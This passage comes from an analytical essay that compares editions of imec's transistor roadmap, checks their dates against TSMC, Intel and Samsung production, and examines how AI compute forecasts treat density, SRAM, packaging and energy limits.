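| A14 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| A10 | 2029 | 2031 | 2030–31 |
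| A7 | 2031 | 2034 | 2033 |
| A5 | (2033) | 2037 | 2035–36 |
| A3 | (2035) | 2040 | 2038 |
| A2 | (2037) | 2043 | about 2041 |

The March dates come from Mujtaba's article, which credits the Chinese site 36kr. The article's text puts A5 in 2036, but its tables put it in 2037. I think 2037 is probably correct, because each of the other nodes in that edition comes three years after the one before.

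The March 2026 edition of imec's roadmap places A2 six years later than the June 2025 edition did, and the May edition brings it forward by two years. The spacing between nodes explains these changes, while nothing in imec's laboratory results does. A new node arrives every two years in the June 2025 edition and every three in the March 2026 edition. The May edition fits a step of two and a half years after A14, which would also explain why some of its dates straddle two years. The March and May editions give the same date for A14, and the gap between them then grows by half a year with each node.

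Imec therefore seems to set its later dates by choosing a pace and counting forward rather than estimating how long each technology will take. If so, the dates for A3 and A2 contain almost no information beyond the assumed pace. A forecaster would do better to take the order and dimensions of the nodes from imec and estimate the pace separately. The dimensions have also changed, though less than the dates. The A14 cell was 90 nm high in the 2022 edition and has been 115 nm since 2025.

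### The CFET moves to A5

On 25 November 2026, 快科技 reported that Vandenameele now expected the CFET to become commercially viable only in 2036, at A5. DoNews' *imec推迟CFET商业化时间至2036年0.5nm节点* (2026) carried the same statement. Neither report identifies the original interview or speech. DoNews also lists reasons for the delay, but its page is labelled as AI-generated, so these may not be imec's reasons.

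The statement is plausible, because imec had become less definite about A7 over the year. In February, it expected the CFET to take over at that node. In May, Ryckaert called A7 "the fourth generation of nanosheet" and described the CFET as a contender that "could start emerging" there. By September, imec listed several options for A7, including nanosheets pushed to their limit and chips divided into layers under CMOS 2.0, though it still thought the CFET would "most likely" arrive from A7 onwards.

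Vandenameele's date moves the CFET one node later, to the node where the 2022 edition had placed it. The date is four years later than the 2022 edition's and five years later than the June 2025 edition's. The schedule for the nodes themselves doesn't change, since the May edition already had A5 in 2035–36.

The effect on density depends on whether nanosheets or forksheets can reach the 80 nm cell height planned for A7. If they can, the footprints in the May edition still hold. If cells stay at 98 nm, A7 will be no denser than A10, and A5 will have to shrink the footprint by 35% in one step, using a transistor that no one has yet mass-produced.

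## 2022 to 2026: how forecasters use the roadmap and how well it has predicted

Imec's roadmap circulates widely in the chip industry, but the main forecasts of AI computing power get their chip assumptions elsewhere.

ASML included imec's slides in its investor presentations in 2021 and 2022. This use is somewhat circular, because the roadmap includes a schedule for ASML's newest machines and the two organisations work closely together. For example, ASML supported the installation of a High-NA machine at imec in Leuven, planned for 2026. Market analysts and journalists mostly relay the roadmap. *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), published by the news service of the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, summarises a TechNews article that cites Tom's Hardware. The news service works independently of TrendForce's researchers, so the article is not evidence that the firm uses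 imec's dates in its own forecasts.

### What AI forecasters use instead

A transistor roadmap would have been most useful for Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and GPUs are the chips that run most AI systems. The researchers fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables explained almost all the progress: the number of cores (the units that do the calculations) and the "process size", which is the node name in nanometres. They extended both trends until the process size reached a physical limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm, and the cores could not be made any simpler. In this model, GPUs stop improving between 2027 and 2035. For the outlook on transistors, Epoch AI cited Intel and the IEEE roadmap, in which dimensions stop shrinking around 2028. It did not cite imec.

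Imec's figures show why a physical limit should not be applied to a node name. The name reaches 0.7 nm at A7, but the wires there are still about 18 nm apart, and the cell footprint shrinks by another 42% by A3. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but kept it because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Predicting GPU performance* recommended using transistor density instead. Epoch AI's model also excludes 3D designs, so it would leave out any gain from CFETs.

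Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many calculations a chip could ever do per joule of energy. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

wire energy per calculation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way. They took the cautious end of some of their ranges from the IEEE roadmap. In that roadmap, the gate pitch falls from 48 to 38 nm by 2037 and the voltage from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, while capacitance stays the same. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate pitch, as the researchers assumed, wire energy falls by a factor of only (48/38) × (0.7/0.6)², or about 1.7. Imec's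 gate pitch of 39 nm for A3 gives the same result.

Using imec's roadmap instead of the IEEE's would therefore have changed little. Most of the 200-fold gain goes beyond what either roadmap projects and would require much lower voltages, much smaller transistors or simpler circuits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* takes its limit for today's type of chip from this estimate, so it relies indirectly on the IEEE's figures.

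Forecasts for the next few years rely on chipmakers' plans and past trends. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) assumed that AI chip performance would keep improving by about 40% a year. Its production figures came largely from TSMC's expansion plans. The main constraints on production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to fast memory, and the supply of that memory.

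In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Dean extended an Epoch AI trend to estimate that more efficient chips would contribute a factor of 1.35, and expected higher production to contribute a factor of 1.65. The forecast covers a move from TSMC's N4 process to N3, which was already in production, so Dean had little need for a roadmap that extends to 2041.

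Later work follows the same approach. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's and adds announced data centre projects. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends existing trends to the end of the decade. Few AI forecasts seem to use imec's roadmap directly.

### How fast density grows on the roadmap

The roadmap's own dimensions suggest why AI forecasters have managed without it. From N2 to A3, the cell footprint shrinks by a factor of 3.25 (from 6,336 to 1,950 nm²). N2 entered production in 2025 and imec expects A3 in 2038, which is 13 years later, so density is multiplied each year by:

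3.25^(1/13) = 1.095

Density therefore grows by about 9.5% a year and doubles every 7.6 years. The dates vary between editions, but this has little effect on the growth rate. With the same dimensions, the March 2026 date for A3 (2040) gives 8.2% a year, and the date implied by the June 2025 edition (2035) gives 12.5%.

AI computing power has grown far faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If density contributes a factor of 1.095 a year, everything else must contribute a factor of about 3.

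In its report on the 2025 edition, PC Gamer estimated that processors would have about 300 billion transistors in 2039. It attributed this figure to the roadmap but calculated it by extending a past trend, without using any of the roadmap's dimensions. An Intel processor from 2011 had 1.1 billion transistors and a recent one has just under 18 billion, a 16-fold increase in about 14 years, and PC Gamer assumed another increase of the same size. If density grew by 9.5% a year, 18 billion transistors would become about 64 billion in the same silicon area. Larger or stacked chips could make up the difference, but the footprint provides no evidence that they will.

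### Where the rest of the growth comes from

Much of the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power comes from making more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* uses estimates, some from TrendForce, that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year. To account for the 3.3-fold growth, computing power per packaged wafer would also have to grow about 1.5-fold a year. This split is rough because the figures for capacity and total computing power cover different periods.

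The packages are also getting larger. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to do six times as many calculations per second as the H100, with about 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of area would then rise 2.5-fold in three years, and density can explain only part of that. Dean credited the move from N4 to N3 with a 1.7-fold gain in performance. But *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of a 2021 AI hardware forecast, found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020. The review attributes some of the recent rise in AI performance to chip design, especially the use of more transistors in large grids of multipliers.

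Shorter number formats have also helped. Multiplying numbers with fewer bits (binary digits) takes smaller circuits, and Ho and colleagues assumed that halving the bits cuts the energy to a quarter. Comparisons between chips are therefore unreliable unless they use the same format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that a popular measure of Nvidia's progress mixes 16-bit and 4-bit results and shows nearly double the progress that the paper finds. Chips that already use 4-bit numbers can halve the bits only twice more.

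Dean expected annual spending on AI data centres to rise from $110 billion in 2023 to $1 trillion in 2027.

AI chips have also been able to take factory capacity from other products. Dean estimated that they used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023 and could use up to about 40% by 2027. After that, Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts slower growth, because companies increasingly have to build new data centres and chip factories instead of renting or buying existing hardware.

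Density would matter much more if AI chips already filled the most advanced factories. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new wafer capacity and a 9.5% annual gain in density would together add only 18% a year. The pace of imec's roadmap has little effect on a forecast for 2027 but could greatly affect one for 2035.

### What the footprint does not measure

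The footprint covers only logic, but processors also contain a lot of cache memory (SRAM), whose cells have barely shrunk since 2020. TSMC and Intel both claim a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre for their 2 nm-class processes. *The pace of progress 4 years later* calculates that this is an increase of just under 20%. The review also expresses regret at not foreseeing in 2021 how serious this problem would become.

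On a chip that is 30% SRAM and 70% logic by area, the same circuits will need 0.7/3.25 + 0.3/1.2 = 0.47 of their original area if logic becomes 3.25 times as dense by A3 and SRAM gains another 20%. The whole chip is then 2.1 times as dense, a gain of 6% a year, compared with 9.5% for logic alone. Imec's simulated CFET memory would gain more than 20%, but nobody has produced it in volume.

Stacking has the opposite effect, because the footprint doesn't include what a chipmaker gains by moving the cache under the logic, as CMOS 2.0 proposes. However, each extra layer would add to the manufacturing cost.

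The footprint also does not measure energy per calculation, which may matter more for AI. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, a denser chip that uses the same energy per calculation adds no computing power. Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the largest AI training runs before chip production did. It found that the energy efficiency of GPUs used for AI improved by about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024.

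### The dates against production

Imec's 2022 roadmap dated N3 to 2022, N2 to 2024 and A14 to 2026. TSMC ramped up N3 in 2023, had N2 in high-volume production by late 2025 and plans to start A14 in late 2028. Imec was therefore about a year early on N3, more than a year early on N2 and, if TSMC keeps to its plan, more than two years early on A14. The error grows with the distance of the forecast, though three nodes are a small sample. Intel might have met imec's date for N2 with its 20A process, planned for 2024, but it cancelled 20A and moved on to 18A.

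By May 2026 imec had moved A14 to 2028, which is much closer to the chipmakers' plans. The table compares that edition of the roadmap with Tom's Hardware's report of TSMC's and Intel's plans and its later report of Samsung's.

| Source of the plan | Start of the 1.4 nm-class node | First use of High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| imec, May 2026 | 2028 | A14 |
| TSMC | late 2028, with the ramp in 2029 | after A14 |
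| Intel | similar to TSMC | 14A |
| Samsung | 2029, previously 2027 | 1 nm-class node, around 2030 |

Samsung's two-year delay seems to have been a commercial decision, which a research roadmap can't predict. The company wants to make its 2 nm processes more competitive first, and it has a contract to supply Tesla with AI processors through 2033.

Chipmakers' plans for High-NA differ even more. In January 2026 imec reported that its joint laboratory with ASML had shown the technology could fully support A10. That is good evidence that the machines work, but not that chipmakers need them at A14, where two of the three leading chipmakers plan to do without them. The roadmap is therefore a better guide to what equipment will be available than to what all chipmakers will use.

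The IEEE roadmap has also been too optimistic. *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that the roadmap once put lines with a half-pitch of 8 nm, or a pitch of 16 nm, in 2028 and now puts them in 2033. Imec's 2022 edition also had a metal pitch of 16 nm in 2028, so a forecaster who used imec's roadmap instead of the IEEE's would have made the same mistake. The cell dimensions in imec's May 2026 edition imply that this pitch will now arrive with A5, in 2035–36.

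The IEEE's explanation is that better cell design and advanced packaging have made finer lines less urgent. Imec's figures partly support this. Its newer cell design uses fewer tracks, so its 80 nm cell has been delayed less than the 16 nm pitch. But the cell has still moved from 2028 to 2033, a long delay for a forecast made in 2022.

### IBM's stacked transistor

An announcement by IBM might suggest that imec has become too pessimistic. Chen (2026) reports in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* that on 25 June 2026 IBM presented a 0.7 nm transistor technology built on a 3D platform called Nanostack. IBM said the technology opened the way to at least another decade of scaling. If a chipmaker could bring it into production within five years, it would arrive about five years before the 2036 date that imec's chief executive now gives for the CFET.

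IBM's announcement is compatible with imec's date, however, because IBM announced a research result and imec's date is for commercial use. Nanosheets took about ten years to get from imec's laboratory to TSMC's N2. If IBM's design took as long, it would reach production in about 2036. IBM doesn't mass-produce advanced chips, so another company would have to adopt the design. Chipmakers still have far to go with their own stacked transistors, called CFETs. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC has demonstrated a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, while a desktop processor has billions.

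### The case for and against relying on it

The roadmap has predicted which technologies come next more accurately than when they arrive, and this is the best argument for it. In 2019 imec said that nanosheets would follow FinFETs, and its 2022 edition placed the change at N2, where TSMC made it. In 2022 imec also named memory and power among the obstacles to progress. Forecasters who took that seriously would have paid more attention to SRAM and electricity, both of which have since become pressing problems.

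Even the order of the transistors in the roadmap may not hold, since Intel and TSMC have shown plans that skip the forksheet. *The pace of progress 4 years later* draws a more general lesson from the 2021 forecast: "Novel nanotechnologies just have a really, really bad base rate". In its author's experience, the most ordinary solution usually wins. Imec's roadmap contains several novel transistors in a row, and chipmakers have so far preferred to get more out of their existing designs and machines.

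All of imec's 2022 dates that can so far be checked against production were too early. Imec has an interest in early dates, since its partners sell the equipment on the roadmap and its then chief executive, Luc Van den hove, said in January 2026 that he wanted to establish imec as "a credible and influential AI brand". But ordinary optimism among engineers could explain the errors equally well, and the March 2026 edition, with its three-year steps, shows that imec is willing to publish slower dates.

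Even with better dates, the roadmap would not include production volumes or costs. Higher density makes computing cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. From N2 to A3, the break-even point is a 3.25-fold increase in wafer price, or 9.5% a year. If prices rise faster than that, each transistor will cost more at A3 than at N2, even if imec is right about every dimension and date.
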